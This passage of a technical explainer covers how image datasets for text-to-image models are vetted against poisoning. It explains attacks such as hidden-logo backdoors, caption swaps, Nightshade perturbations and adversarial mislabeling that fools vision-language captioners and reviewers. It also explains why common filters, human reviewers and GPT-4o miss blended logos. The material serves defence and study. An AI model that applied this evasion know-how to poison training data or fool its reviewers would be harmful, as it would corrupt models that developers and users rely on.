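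That one step defeats a comparison with originals, because the second set's pictures never existed without the logo. The person who shares them may also be honest. Checking a synthetic set therefore means asking the uploader which model file generated the images and whether anyone had fine-tuned it. "Stable Diffusion" is not a specific enough answer, because thousands of altered versions share that name. If the uploader still has the file, its hash can show whether it is the official release.

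Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, followed a planted pattern from a diffusion model into an image classifier. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on photographs from ten categories, with the pattern only in the golf ball photographs. They then generated pictures of all ten categories, using just the category names as prompts, and trained a classifier on an equal mixture of real and generated images, aiming to make it label anything with the pattern as a golf ball. This worked on 63.7% of test pictures when the pattern was a set of faint stripes and on 46.5% when it was a more finely detailed texture. The patterns in the test pictures were somewhat stronger than those in the training data, which probably raised both figures.

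The classifier trained with the striped data was right on 84.8% of ordinary pictures, compared with 82.4% for one trained only on clean, real photographs. Synthetic data can evidently improve accuracy even when it is poisoned, so the victim would have had little reason to be dissatisfied with it.

Simple patterns survived passing through a generator better than detailed ones. In a separate test with small images and a diffusion model trained from scratch, the stripes worked on 96.8% of pictures when the classifier learned directly from poisoned photographs, and on 99.6% when the pattern came through the generator. For a detailed pattern, the rate fell from 97.7% to 75.0%. With ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, the detailed pattern's success rate was only 2.5%, and Lu and colleagues needed a special training procedure to raise it. They attribute the low rate to compression into latents,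 which loses fine detail, and to denoising, which smooths it away. Both should affect a visible logo less. However, the final model in their experiments is always a classifier, so the evidence that a logo passes from one text-to-image model to another comes from Jang and colleagues' test.

A generator that nobody has tampered with can also introduce patterns. If it tends to produce the same kind of face, lighting or background whatever the prompt, a model trained on its images learns that pattern in the same way as a hidden logo. Most of Fine-T2I's images come from one generator, Z-Image, because FLUX2, the other generator that Ma and colleagues used, needs much more compute. Selection can strengthen these patterns. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues generated up to three candidates and kept the one that an automatic aesthetic predictor scored highest, so the dataset over-represents the kinds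 of image that predictor rates highly.

An unpoisoned FLUX often draws brand logos on laptops, so a synthetic dataset made with it would probably contain them too. Anyone who finds a recurring symbol in synthetic data can check whether the generator is the source by running the official version on a few hundred of the dataset's prompts. If the symbol appears about as often in the new images, the official generator probably produces it without any tampering. If it never appears, someone probably added it to the dataset's images or used an altered model. This test works for open models such as Z-Image, but it is harder for Midjourney because outsiders can't obtain the model and the company may have changed it since the dataset was made.

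### What Hugging Face and Civitai scan for

Hugging Face scans datasets for malware. Its *Malware Scanning* page explains that it runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on every file in a repository each time someone commits a change. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV for all public files on the site. A Hugging Face blog post describes a second scan, which lists the code that a pickle file would import. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages describe further tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, which look for harmful code in model files.

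Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners, for both models and datasets. VirusTotal (2025) named data poisoning among the threats to AI when it announced this, but the tools it listed analyse code and look for unsafe file formats. None of these scans compares the pictures in a dataset with one another. An image with a logo in the scenery is a valid, harmless file, so the scans correctly mark it "ok" even if it was added to poison the dataset.

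Civitai checks what images depict in order to find forbidden or wrongly rated content. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), its account of its moderation, lists classification of generated and uploaded images, detection of real people and of child abuse material, and text scanning. Users also rate images millions of times a month in a moderation game. These checks aren't designed to find something like a small invented emblem on a backpack, which is neither forbidden nor a rating error. The account doesn't mention training datasets or any search for elements that recur across images.

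Civitai has also told the child-safety organization Thorn that it has no training datasets to curate or clean, because it hosts other people's models and doesn't develop its own. Portnoff (2025) recorded this answer in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* without auditing it. The question was about abuse material in a company's own training data. The answer therefore shows that Civitai limits its responsibility for cleaning datasets to models it develops, but not that it ignores the images its users train on.

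Other users may notice problems that the scanners miss. When someone reports a repository on Hugging Face, the site opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A dataset's discussions are quick to read, as are those of any model fine-tuned on it, where people would be more likely to complain about unrequested symbols in their images.

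## Screening images one at a time

Dataset builders routinely filter out images that are ugly, forbidden or badly captioned. Nearly all of their filters do per-image screening, which judges each image, with or without its caption, separately from the rest. Someone vetting a downloaded dataset can run the same filters, which are fairly good at catching wrong captions, one kind of poisoning. A logo blended into the scenery usually passes all of them because the image is good and its caption is accurate.

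### The usual filters

The most common filter applies the CLIP score to each training image and its caption. If $u$ is the embedding of an image $x$, and $v$ is the embedding of its caption $c$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,c)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The score could in theory reach 1, but a good match often scores only about 0.3. A pipeline sets a cut-off and discards every image-caption pair that scores below it. This removes pictures whose captions are file names, advertising copy or text about something else.

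CLIP scores how well an image matches its caption, so an offensive image with an accurate caption can still score high. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found toxic and offensive content in LAION-400M, even though the dataset's makers had filtered it with CLIP.

Other filters examine the image without its caption. An aesthetic predictor is a network that estimates how attractive people would find an image, and it rejects blurred, dull or messy ones. A watermark detector finds stamped text and agency marks, and could have removed many of the Getty photographs whose watermarks later appeared in Stable Diffusion's output. A safety classifier rejects nudity, violence and other forbidden content. It is trained on labelled examples, and Yang and colleagues note that the classifiers used on generated images often fail on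 new kinds of inappropriate content. A safety classifier might recognize a well-known hate symbol if it is large enough, but an invented emblem doesn't belong to any forbidden category.

The newest kind of filter is a vision-language model prompted with a list of questions about each image. Ma and colleagues relied heavily on one when they built Fine-T2I, whose filters are a good example of current practice. They started with prompts written by a language model and used a safety model to remove those involving violent crime, child sexual exploitation or invasions of privacy. The safety model processed only text, so it couldn't detect anything in the images.

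Next, they generated the images and kept those with an aesthetic score above 5.5, which they consider very high quality. To check each image against its prompt, they considered two automatic scores, HPSv2 and HPSv3, but found that these often missed small mismatches and common generation faults. They instead used a vision-language model that reasons before it answers, and told it to reply only "True" or "False". The model was instructed to reject an image if a requested object was missing, the count was wrong or a word was misspelled. It was also told to reject images with extra fingers, floating objects, watermarks or scribbles that resemble signatures. Together, the aesthetic cut-off and this check removed about 70% of the pairs.

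This audit is strict, but it mostly checks for missing or malformed elements. The instructions allow unrequested details "only if they enhance the scene" and don't violate the prompt or the laws of physics. A small emblem printed neatly on a backpack would probably pass, while a smeared or floating one would fail.

The photographs in Fine-T2I went through fewer checks. Ma and colleagues downloaded 421,863 and kept the 40% that had an aesthetic score of at least 6.5 and weren't extremely large. A vision-language model then wrote the captions. None of these steps would reject an attractive photograph for containing a logo. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted quality and had generated most of the dataset's images themselves, but anyone who runs the same filters on a stranger's upload also has to worry about tampering.

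### Catching swapped captions

In caption-swap poisoning, the attacker gives a picture a caption that names a different object. If enough pictures of dogs have captions that say "cat", the model learns to draw a dog when someone asks for a cat. Per-image screening should work well against this attack, because each altered caption contradicts its picture.

Chang and colleagues tested this with 500 dog-related images from SBU Captions, a public collection. They replaced the original captions with "a photo of a dog". The attack then changed "dog" to "cat" and added a trigger string. They compared four checks by detection rate, the share of poisoned images a check flags, and false positive rate, the share of clean images it wrongly flags.

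The CLIP score caught 77.2% of the swapped captions at a false positive rate of 19%, a modest result for such a plain contradiction. Dogs and cats are similar animals, and "a photo of a cat" shares most of its words with the true caption, so the swap probably lowers a single score for the whole sentence only slightly.

Training loss did much worse, catching 18% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 11%. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced this check, which flags images with unusually high loss. Flagging 11% of the images at random would have caught 11% of the poisoned ones, so the loss added little, probably because it depends far more on how complicated an image is than on one wrong word in its caption. Ma and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned LlamaGen on several datasets. A set of simple pictures with little background gave the lowest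 loss, but the model trained on Fine-T2I produced better images.

Another check generated a new image from each caption with Stable Diffusion and flagged the image-caption pair if the new image differed too much from the original. It caught 26% at a false positive rate of 16%. Two pictures of a dog can differ in breed, pose and background, so a large difference is weak evidence of a wrong caption.

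The fourth check was Chang and colleagues' own system, ConceptLens, which caught every swapped caption with a false positive rate of 0.4%. It uses ALBEF, an existing network trained on 14.1 million captioned images, to compute three kinds of feature for each image-caption pair.

The first feature is the similarity between the embeddings of the image and the whole caption, much like a CLIP score. For the second, ConceptLens hides one word of the caption and has the network predict it from the image and the remaining words. If the picture contains a dog and the hidden word is "cat", the network should give "cat" a low probability. This test is much more sensitive to a mismatch than the overall similarity, because words such as "a photo of" can't mask it.

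The third feature is a map of where each word matches the image. ALBEF divides the image into small squares and calculates how strongly each word is connected with each square. The word "dog" should be connected mainly with the squares that contain the dog. A word for something absent from the image has no matching squares, so its map is likely to be weak or scattered.

ConceptLens then needs a rule for deciding which features are abnormal. Chang and colleagues fitted a detector to clean images only, assuming that their features follow a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. If $x$ now stands for the list of features of one pair, $\mu$ for the average list and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the distance of the pair from the centre is

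$$D_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The detector flags pairs whose distance is too large. The covariance matters because a combination of features can be unusual even if each feature is normal on its own. For example, if overall similarity and word probability usually rise together, a pair with fairly high similarity and fairly low word probability gets a large distance.

Chang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of faulty samples that a check mislabels as originals, but their numbers make sense only with the ordinary definition. ConceptLens caught every faulty sample, so its rate under their definition would be 0%, but they report 0.4%.

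The perfect detection rate comes from an easy setting. All the pictures had the same subject and all the clean captions were the same sentence, so the clean features probably lay close together and a different noun stood out. A real set has dogs, kitchens and slices of cake with captions of every length, so its clean features will be much more spread out. The person vetting it may also lack images known to be clean for fitting the detector. If Chang and colleagues measured the 0.4% rate on 500 clean pairs, it represents only two images, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

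### What these rates mean for 3,000 images

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the images are poisoned. Suppose that a set has 3,000 images, and 150 of them (5%) have swapped captions. The precision is the share of flagged images that are really poisoned. For a poisoning ratio $r$, a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, it is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}$$

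The table applies the rates that Chang and colleagues measured to this set.

| Check | Detection rate | False positive rate | Caught, of 150 | False alarms, of 2,850 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 77.2% | 19% | 116 | 542 | 18% |
| Comparison with a generated image | 26% | 16% | 39 | 456 | 8% |
| Training loss | 18% | 11% | 27 | 314 | 8% |
| ConceptLens | 100% | 0.4% | 150 | 11 | 93% |

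The CLIP score catches about 116 of the 150 poisoned images, but it also flags about 540 clean ones, so more than four out of five flagged images are clean. This is tolerable for swapped captions, since a person can see at a glance that a picture captioned as a cat shows a dog. ConceptLens would flag about 161 images, nearly all of them poisoned. Even if its false positive rate were actually 1.4%, its precision would still be about 79%.

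Another option is to discard every flagged image without looking at it. With the CLIP score, this leaves about 2,343 images, 34 of them poisoned, which lowers the poisoning ratio from 5% to about 1.5%. It also discards a fifth of the good images. That may be acceptable for a large general set, but a style set of 78 cards would lose about 15.

Precision also falls as poisoning gets rarer. If only 30 of the 3,000 images had swapped captions, the CLIP score's precision would drop to about 4%, and ConceptLens's to about 72%. If none did, the CLIP score would still flag 570 images, so a large number of flagged images is no evidence that someone has poisoned a set.

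### Why a logo contradicts nothing

All of these rates are for wrong captions. In the Pepsi experiment, where the captions said "cola" and the pictures showed Pepsi, Chang and colleagues found that ConceptLens couldn't filter the images out before training. They explain that the method still depends on agreement between text and image, and that the shift in meaning is "too weak to catch".

Each of the three features gives a normal result for a picture of a Pepsi can captioned as cola. The similarity between image and caption is high because Pepsi is a cola. If ConceptLens hides the word "cola", the word is easy to predict from the can, and the logo may even help. The map for "cola" falls on the can, as it should.

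An invented emblem on a backpack is harder still to detect, because no word in the caption refers to it. ConceptLens searches the picture for each word in the caption, so it never checks the emblem. Checking every object in the picture against the caption would flag the emblem, but also everything else the caption leaves out. A photograph captioned "a red bus" may also show a bicycle, a shop sign, two pedestrians and a number plate, and a single image gives no way to tell which uncaptioned object, if any, an attacker added.

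Jang and colleagues measured how much the logos in their Silent Branding images changed the CLIP score between each image and its caption. The blended logos changed the score by 0.008 on average, both for the Midjourney images and for the tarot cards. Logos pasted at random places changed it by 0.015 and 0.010, respectively. If a filter rejects images that score below 0.28, an image that starts at 0.31 would typically still pass after a blended logo is added, with a score between 0.302 and 0.318.

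The image embedding itself moves a good deal more than that. If $u$ and $u'$ are the embeddings of an original Midjourney image and its altered copy, scaled to length 1, their average similarity of 0.970 corresponds to a distance of

$$\|u'-u\|=\sqrt{2-2\times 0.970}\approx 0.245$$

If $v$ is the caption's embedding, also scaled to length 1, the CLIP score changes by $(u'-u)\cdot v$. It could have changed by as much as 0.245 if the logo had moved the image's embedding straight towards or away from the caption's. The actual change of 0.008 is about 3% of that, which is roughly what a step of the same length in a random direction would produce, because CLIP's embeddings have several hundred dimensions. These figures are averages, so the calculation is approximate, but it suggests that the direction in which a logo moves the embedding is almost unrelated to the caption. The image encoder's output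 therefore contains information about the logo, but nearly all of it is lost in the comparison with the caption.

A CLIP filter should therefore flag poisoned and clean images at almost the same rate. If its cut-off rejects 19% of clean images, it will reject about 19% of images with a hidden logo too, perhaps slightly more. In the set of 3,000, it would reject about 29 of the 150 poisoned images along with 540 clean ones, a precision of 5%, which is about the same as choosing images at random.

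A program that recognizes logos might flag known brands, such as the Pepsi cans, and someone who doesn't want any brands in a model's output could remove every image it flags. Chang and colleagues discuss a filter like this for generated images and point out that it would have difficulty detecting a completely new brand. The same limit applies to training images, so the filter could miss the logo of a new company or an obscure symbol that an attacker wants to promote.

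### Human reviewers and GPT-4o

Checking whether an image matches its caption is a narrow test, and a person might notice a logo simply because it looks out of place. Jang and colleagues tested this by showing people 25 poisoned images, all with the same logo, along with 25 originals. For each image, participants decided whether it was suitable for training, answered questions about its quality, and marked it if they thought someone had manipulated it.

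Participants rejected only 0.52% to 1.50% of images, whether poisoned or original, in both the Midjourney and the tarot sets. At a rate of 1%, only about one reviewer in four would reject even one of the 25 poisoned images. Participants easily spotted logos pasted at random places, so human review has some value because it forces an attacker to do the harder work of blending each logo into its scene.

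Half of the images in this test had the same logo, a far higher share than most people vetting a set would face. If the participants had noticed the repetition, they would presumably have started rejecting images. The low rates suggest that reviewing images one at a time, with a question about each, isn't enough to make a person notice a repeated mark. However, the participants were judging suitability and quality, and didn't know which logo to look for. Someone who has been warned about small recurring emblems would probably do better.

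GPT-4o, judging the images by the same criteria, rejected about 6.2% of the poisoned images, somewhat more than the human reviewers did. But Jang and colleagues found that this was close to its false positive rate on the originals. If the two rates were equal, GPT-4o would flag about 9 of the 150 poisoned images in the set of 3,000, and about 177 of the clean ones.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and vision-language models have improved greatly since then. A newer model can probably detect small details much better, so the 6.2% figure is a poor guide to what a model reviewer would catch today. No one appears to have published the same test with a 2026 model.

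Better vision solves only part of the problem, because a model that sees the emblem on the backpack clearly must still decide whether it is a reason to reject the image. If the model is asked whether the image is suitable for training or matches its prompt, the right answer for a neatly printed emblem is yes. Rejecting every image with a logo or symbol would also remove ordinary images of street scenes, sports shirts and laptops. Asking the model to list the symbols in each image is more useful, but the list is informative only when compared with the lists for other images.

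Anyone who plans to rely on a current model can test it first, for example by adding a small mark to half of 50 trusted images and having the model review all 50 in random order, with the same instructions as for the real set. The result is the difference between its rejection rates for marked and unmarked images. Pasted marks are easier to spot than blended ones, so a model that passes may still miss the blended marks used in Silent Branding, but one that fails will almost certainly miss them. With only 25 images of each kind, a model that rejects three marked images and one unmarked one may just be guessing.

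### When the reviewer is the target

An attacker can also target the vision-language model directly. Developers use these models to caption training images too, and *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies images altered so that the model describes them wrongly. The result is much like caption-swap poisoning, except that the victim's own software generates the false caption.

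Wu and colleagues attacked commercial models from Google and Microsoft without access to the models' inner workings, and succeeded over 73% of the time. They conclude that defences can be effective, but that an attacker who knows about a defence can get around it. They expect the contest between attackers and defenders to lower the quality of training data and make image models more expensive to develop.

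Their attack makes a model misdescribe a picture rather than overlook a logo. Silent Branding doesn't need this, because its images already passed GPT-4o's review at nearly the same rate as clean ones. Still, their result is evidence against treating a vision-language model's approval as proof that an image is clean.

Altered images also affect a common way of cleaning a shared set, which is to discard the old captions and have a model write new ones. This removes any captions the uploader swapped, but the altered images may cause the model to write new false ones. Checking the new captions with a different network is a sensible precaution, since an alteration that works on one model may not work on another. A CLIP score or ConceptLens could do this, because both can detect false captions. The protection is weaker if the checking network resembles the one that wrote the captions, or if the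 attacker designed the alterations to work on both.

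## Testing for alterations too faint to see

A person can overlook an alteration because it is too faint to see, or because it is visible but blends into the picture, as Silent Branding's logos do. Other programs change almost every pixel of an image by too little to notice, and some detectors find these changes with hardly any errors. Artists and dataset owners use the best-known of these programs to protect their work, so a faint change doesn't necessarily mean someone has attacked the dataset.

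### How Nightshade and Glaze change an image

Nightshade and Glaze are programs that artists run on their pictures before posting them online. People have downloaded the two programs more than 8.8 million times, according to the project page of LightShed, a tool that detects and removes the changes they make to pictures.

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade for creators whose opt-out requests AI developers ignore. It relies on the fact that most image models train on an encoder's output rather than on the pixels themselves, so two pictures that look different to a person can look nearly the same to the model. Nightshade starts with a real picture of a dog and its correct caption, and uses an image model to generate a picture of a cat. It then searches for a small change to the dog picture that brings the two close together in the model's features:

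$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^a)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\| < p$$

Here $x$ is the dog picture, $\delta$ is the change, $x^a$ is the generated cat, $F$ computes the features and $D$ measures the distance between them. The limit $p$ keeps the change hard to see. A person still sees a correctly captioned dog, but the model trains on features much like a cat's. The generated cats all come from the same plain prompt, so they look alike and shift the model in the same direction.

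Shan and colleagues added altered pictures to 100,000 ordinary ones and used the mixture to update three existing models, including SDXL. With 50 altered pictures, the attack succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. An attack that only gave pictures the wrong caption needed 500 to 1,000 of them to work well. As in the Pepsi experiment, so few altered pictures are enough because any one word appears in few captions. About 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a large web dataset, contain the word "dog", so 100,000 pictures would include about 100 with "dog" in the caption. Adding 50 altered dog pictures would make them a third of the dog pictures in the mixture.

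A model trained on Nightshade images draws the wrong subject or a malformed one, such as a dog with six legs. The damage also spreads to related words. When the target was "fantasy art", for example, pictures of dragons got worse. These errors look quite different from a recurring logo.

Glaze protects an artist's style from people who fine-tune a model on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures. *GLEAN* (Kim and Woo, 2024) describes how it works. Glaze measures the style of a picture, chooses a moderately different one, and makes a copy of the picture in that style. It then slightly changes the original so that a model detects the features of the copy. A model fine-tuned on the result learns the wrong style. The changes sometimes appear as faint ripples in areas of flat colour, so zooming in on a plain sky or wall can reveal them.

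### How LightShed detects them

Anyone can download the programs that add these alterations, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, could run them on clean pictures to produce plenty of training examples for a detector.

LightShed uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an image from the compressed version. An autoencoder usually rebuilds the whole picture it receives, but LightShed's learns to rebuild only the perturbation, which is the change made to the picture. Given an unaltered picture, it should therefore produce a nearly blank image.

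The next step measures how much variation the map contains, using its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of the map's pixels that have the value $k$. A blank map has only one value, so its entropy is 0, while a patterned map has many values and a higher entropy. LightShed flags the picture if $H$ is above a threshold. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) gives the default threshold as about 0.07. Finally, LightShed subtracts the map from the picture to remove the perturbation.

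Foerster and colleagues detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. In a set of 3,000 images with 150 from Nightshade, a detector with these rates would almost certainly find all 150 and raise few or no false alarms. The caption checks did far worse on swapped captions, except for ConceptLens in its easy test.

Martin and colleagues investigated why the perturbations are so easy to detect. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into patterns of different sizes and directions, from broad areas of light and shade to fine texture. The changes from Glaze and Nightshade followed the directions already present in each picture, such as those of its edges and shading, whereas random noise would spread over all directions. Since the picture largely determines the perturbation, a network trained on enough examples can learn to predict the perturbation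 from the picture.

That also limits the detector to the kinds of change it has learned. Martin and colleagues made 288 variants of one clean picture by combining different types of noise, masks and strengths. LightShed detected 93.8% of the variants with Nightshade noise, 50.0% of those with Glaze noise, and none of those with one kind of random noise unlike its training data. The paper presents the first two figures as detection rates for protected artworks, but they appear to come from 48 variants each, many of them weakened or partly masked. The 50.0% figure therefore doesn't show that LightShed misses half of all Glazed pictures.

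A negative result from LightShed is thus good evidence that an image hasn't been through Nightshade, but weak evidence that it hasn't been faintly altered in some other way. Most hobbyists can't run LightShed, because the team shares its code only on request and for research.

### Cleaning images without testing them

Some people skip detection and clean every image before training, but the results depend heavily on the method. Glaze's own paper, *Glaze* (2023), tested adding noise and compressing images, and found that neither defeated the protection. Artists still judged the copied style to be poor after the noisy images were run through another program meant to repair the damage.

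*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results against other perturbations. Textual inversion teaches a model a new subject by training only the embedding of one new word. The researchers altered the training pictures with six methods designed to disrupt this process, none of them Glaze or Nightshade. They then measured how closely the generated pictures resembled clean pictures of the subject by comparing the pictures' embeddings.

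| Treatment | Clean training images | Altered images, average of six methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Regen | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| JPEG and training only at high noise | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| JPEG, high noise and a mask around the subject | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Regen and PDMPure add noise to each picture and remove it with a diffusion model. Regen didn't help on average, and PDMPure harmed clean pictures about as much as the perturbations did. Strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, recovered more than half of the lost similarity while barely harming clean pictures. Training only at high noise helped because the perturbations act mostly when a picture has little noise. A mask excluded everything outside the subject from the loss. Combining compression, high-noise training and the mask matched the result of ordinary training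 on clean pictures.

Newer image models have made cleaning easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models, given a simple text prompt, removed perturbations from six protection schemes more effectively than specialized tools. Kim and Woo had already trained a small network to predict and subtract Glaze's changes. They fine-tuned models on original, Glazed and cleaned artworks, and asked 20 volunteers which model best copied the artist. For Rembrandt, 41% chose the model trained on originals, 43% the one trained on cleaned pictures and 16% the one trained on Glazed pictures. The survey was small, but models trained on cleaned pictures also did much better than those trained on Glazed ones for Doré and Van Gogh.

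Cleaning can also remove parts of the original picture. Kim and Woo's network sometimes mistook wrinkles or paint texture for part of Glaze's alteration. Losing paint texture makes a style dataset much less useful.

### Marks that owners add to trace their data

Some dataset owners don't mind people viewing or downloading their images but want to know if someone trains a model on them. In DIAGNOSIS, an early method for detecting such training, Wang and colleagues slightly warped the images.

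Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, introduced a new method and tested DIAGNOSIS on newer models, using a version that also adds a special word to the captions. At a false positive rate of 1%, this version recognized 99.9% of individual pictures from a marked Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, but only 2.3% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. When a vision-language model had rewritten the captions before training, the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 0.4%, as expected for a mark that depends on a caption word.

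SpectralCanary doesn't change the captions. The owner picks one picture, the canary, and mixes a little of its broad light and shade into every image. If $X$ is the Fourier transform of an image and $V$ that of the canary, the marked image has the transform

$$\hat{X}=(1-\alpha M)\,X+\alpha M\,V$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the broadest patterns and falls smoothly towards 0 for fine detail. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.02, so the canary replaces at most 2% of any part of the image. Ho and colleagues chose broad patterns because neural networks tend to learn these first. The trained models were less reliable at reproducing equally strong marks in middle or fine detail.

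To test a suspect model, the owner trains a classifier on pairs of original and marked images. The owner then generates 30 pictures with the suspect model and uses the classifier to score how likely each one is to carry the mark. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, shows whether these scores are higher than those of pictures from models trained on unmarked data. A simpler version averages the 30 scores and compares the result with a fixed threshold.

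Ho and colleagues tried this on two versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures. They tested ordinary training, random changes to the images during training, rewritten captions, and images regenerated by a diffusion model. Across these eight settings, the classifier recognized an average of 91.1% of individual pictures from marked models at a false positive rate of 1%. The version with the fixed threshold classified 94.8% of models correctly.

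When training included random crops, flips and colour changes, the test identified only 17.0% of the marked Stable Diffusion 3.5 models. It flagged none of the clean models, but there were only 40 across the eight settings, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. The experiments also don't show what happens when someone mixes a marked collection into a much larger unmarked one, which would probably weaken the signal.

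Someone vetting a dataset can't run this test, because it requires the owner's originals and secret canary. The mark survived rewritten captions and regenerated images, so it is hard to remove by accident. Ho and colleagues also made three deliberate attempts, and could remove most of the signal only by badly damaging the images or the model's output.

### When the hidden signal belongs to the owner

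If a detector finds Glaze or Nightshade in a shared dataset, an artist has probably objected to AI training on those pictures. The finding also casts doubt on the dataset's licence, because an uploader who collected the pictures from the web may have had no right to offer them under a permissive licence.

Cleaning the pictures would make them technically usable but wouldn't give anyone permission to use them. US and EU law also restricts removing electronic information that identifies a work's owner, though it is unclear whether this covers a signal like SpectralCanary's. It is safest to leave the pictures out, or to find the artist and ask for permission.

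Owners' marks can also cause trouble for people who act in good faith. Someone might fine-tune on a marked set, publish the model and later be accused of unauthorized use. A record of the data's source and licence would help in such a dispute. Ho and colleagues say that a positive test alone doesn't prove unauthorized use, and that decisions with legal consequences need independent evidence. They also recommend that owners disclose their marks where appropriate.

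### Why these detectors miss a painted-in logo

LightShed is unlikely to flag a picture with a blended logo. Its autoencoder learns to ignore a picture's content and reconstruct the faint change added on top, and a logo printed on a backpack is part of the content. An image model painted the logo with shading and texture that match the scene, so its pixels look much like those of any other printed object. Foerster and colleagues also trained LightShed on the output of protection programs, which doesn't include logos.

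Cleaning fails for a similar reason. JPEG compression discards detail that people barely notice, so it keeps a visible logo. An image-editing model told to remove noise should also keep a neatly printed logo. Masking the loss might happen to help if the logo is outside the subject, but Silent Branding often puts logos on the objects.

An experiment by Ho and colleagues supports this. They used Silent Branding as an owner's mark and compared it with SIREN, a method that adds a faint learned signal. For each, they measured the chance that a picture from a marked model scores higher than one from a clean model; guessing would give 50%. Regenerating the training images with a diffusion model lowered SIREN's figure from 98.4% to 93.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 99.1% to 85.0% for version 3.5. Silent Branding's figure hardly changed for version 1.5 (85.1% to 84.9%) and fell from 78.9% to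 73.4% for version 3.5. Regeneration did less damage to Silent Branding's logo than to SIREN's signal, although the logo was harder to detect to begin with.

These results also provide some independent evidence that Silent Branding works, because a second team found traces of the logo in the output of two models. The effect was fairly weak, with the classifier recognizing only 12.8% of pictures on average at a false positive rate of 1%. The logo may have appeared in more pictures than that, since a classifier can miss it, but Pokémon drawings probably offer few natural places for a logo.

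### Forensic detectors of local edits

Forensic detectors are better suited to this problem. A camera's sensor and the processing that follows leave a faint pattern of noise in a photograph. A program that redraws part of the picture replaces the pattern there, even if the new part looks natural. A forensic detector maps the areas whose noise, sharpness or compression differs from the rest of the picture. It doesn't need the original picture or any knowledge of what the logo looks like.

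The argument for using such a detector on a shared dataset is based on how these detectors work, not on measured results with blended logos. Shrinking a picture or saving it again as a JPEG can erase much of the noise pattern, and people routinely do both before sharing images. An editing program that works on latents may also pass the whole picture through its encoder and decoder, which leaves similar traces everywhere and makes the redrawn area stand out less. Honest edits also cause false alarms, because removing a lamp post or painting over a watermark leaves the same kind of evidence as an attack.

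As with a vision-language model, it makes sense to test a forensic detector on known edits first. For example, a person can redraw a small area in each of 20 trusted photographs with an ordinary editing tool, then save them at the same size and compression as the dataset's images. If the detector finds only a few of these areas, a clean result on the dataset is weak evidence that its images are unaltered. If it finds most of them and rarely flags the unedited photographs, its maps show which parts of the dataset's images to examine more closely.

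Synthetic datasets are harder to test because generated pictures have no camera noise for an edit to disturb. A detector trained on photographs may flag the whole picture or nothing at all. Image models leave faint traces of their own, so a detector sensitive to differences between generators might find a logo that one model added to another's picture, such as a Midjourney image. Detection is probably harder still if the same model made both the picture and the edit.

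Detectors of local edits cannot help when a poisoned model generated the whole picture. The model produces the logo and the scene around it in the same run, so there is no edited area to find.

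## Searching the whole dataset for repeated patterns

Set-level screening compares images with one another to find patterns that recur across the dataset. It suits hidden logos better than checks of single images, because an attacker can make each logo look natural, and a logo that a poisoned model generates along with the rest of a picture leaves no edited area. The logo must still recur in many pictures, or the attack loses most of its effect.

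### Why the pattern has to recur

One picture with a small star on a dog's collar is unremarkable. If the same star also appears on a mug and a shop sign in other pictures, the repetition is probably not a coincidence, even though each picture looks normal on its own.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, make a similar argument about data poisoning in general. They approximate the effect of the poisoned examples by adding up the contributions of the patterns those examples share. In simplified symbols,

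$$\Delta J \approx r \sum_z p_z\, g_z$$

Here $\Delta J$ is how much the poisoning strengthens the behaviour the attacker wants, and $r$ is the poisoning ratio. For each pattern $z$, $p_z$ is the share of poisoned examples that contain it, and $g_z$ is how much one such example moves the model towards that behaviour on average.

In Silent Branding, every poisoned image carries the same logo, so the sum reduces to $r$ times the push from one image. An attacker who lowers $r$ needs a stronger push from each image to get the same effect. Nightshade gets that stronger push by computing a specific change for each image. Silent Branding doesn't optimize its images for any particular model, so its attack depends mainly on the ratio $r$. The paper describes a trade-off in which a higher ratio makes the attack more effective but also easier to detect.

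### Showing GPT-4o several images at once

Jang and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to screen images as a set. When they asked about poisoned images separately, GPT-4o labeled them natural. They then asked about four images in one conversation, so that the earlier images and answers stayed in context. In their published example, GPT-4o accepted the first image, rejected the second for an unnatural logo, and rejected the other two because they had the same logo.

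They also joined four images into one picture and asked GPT-4o about them together. It rejected two for an unnatural logo and accepted the other two. This approach often exposed the attack but missed some of the poisoned images.

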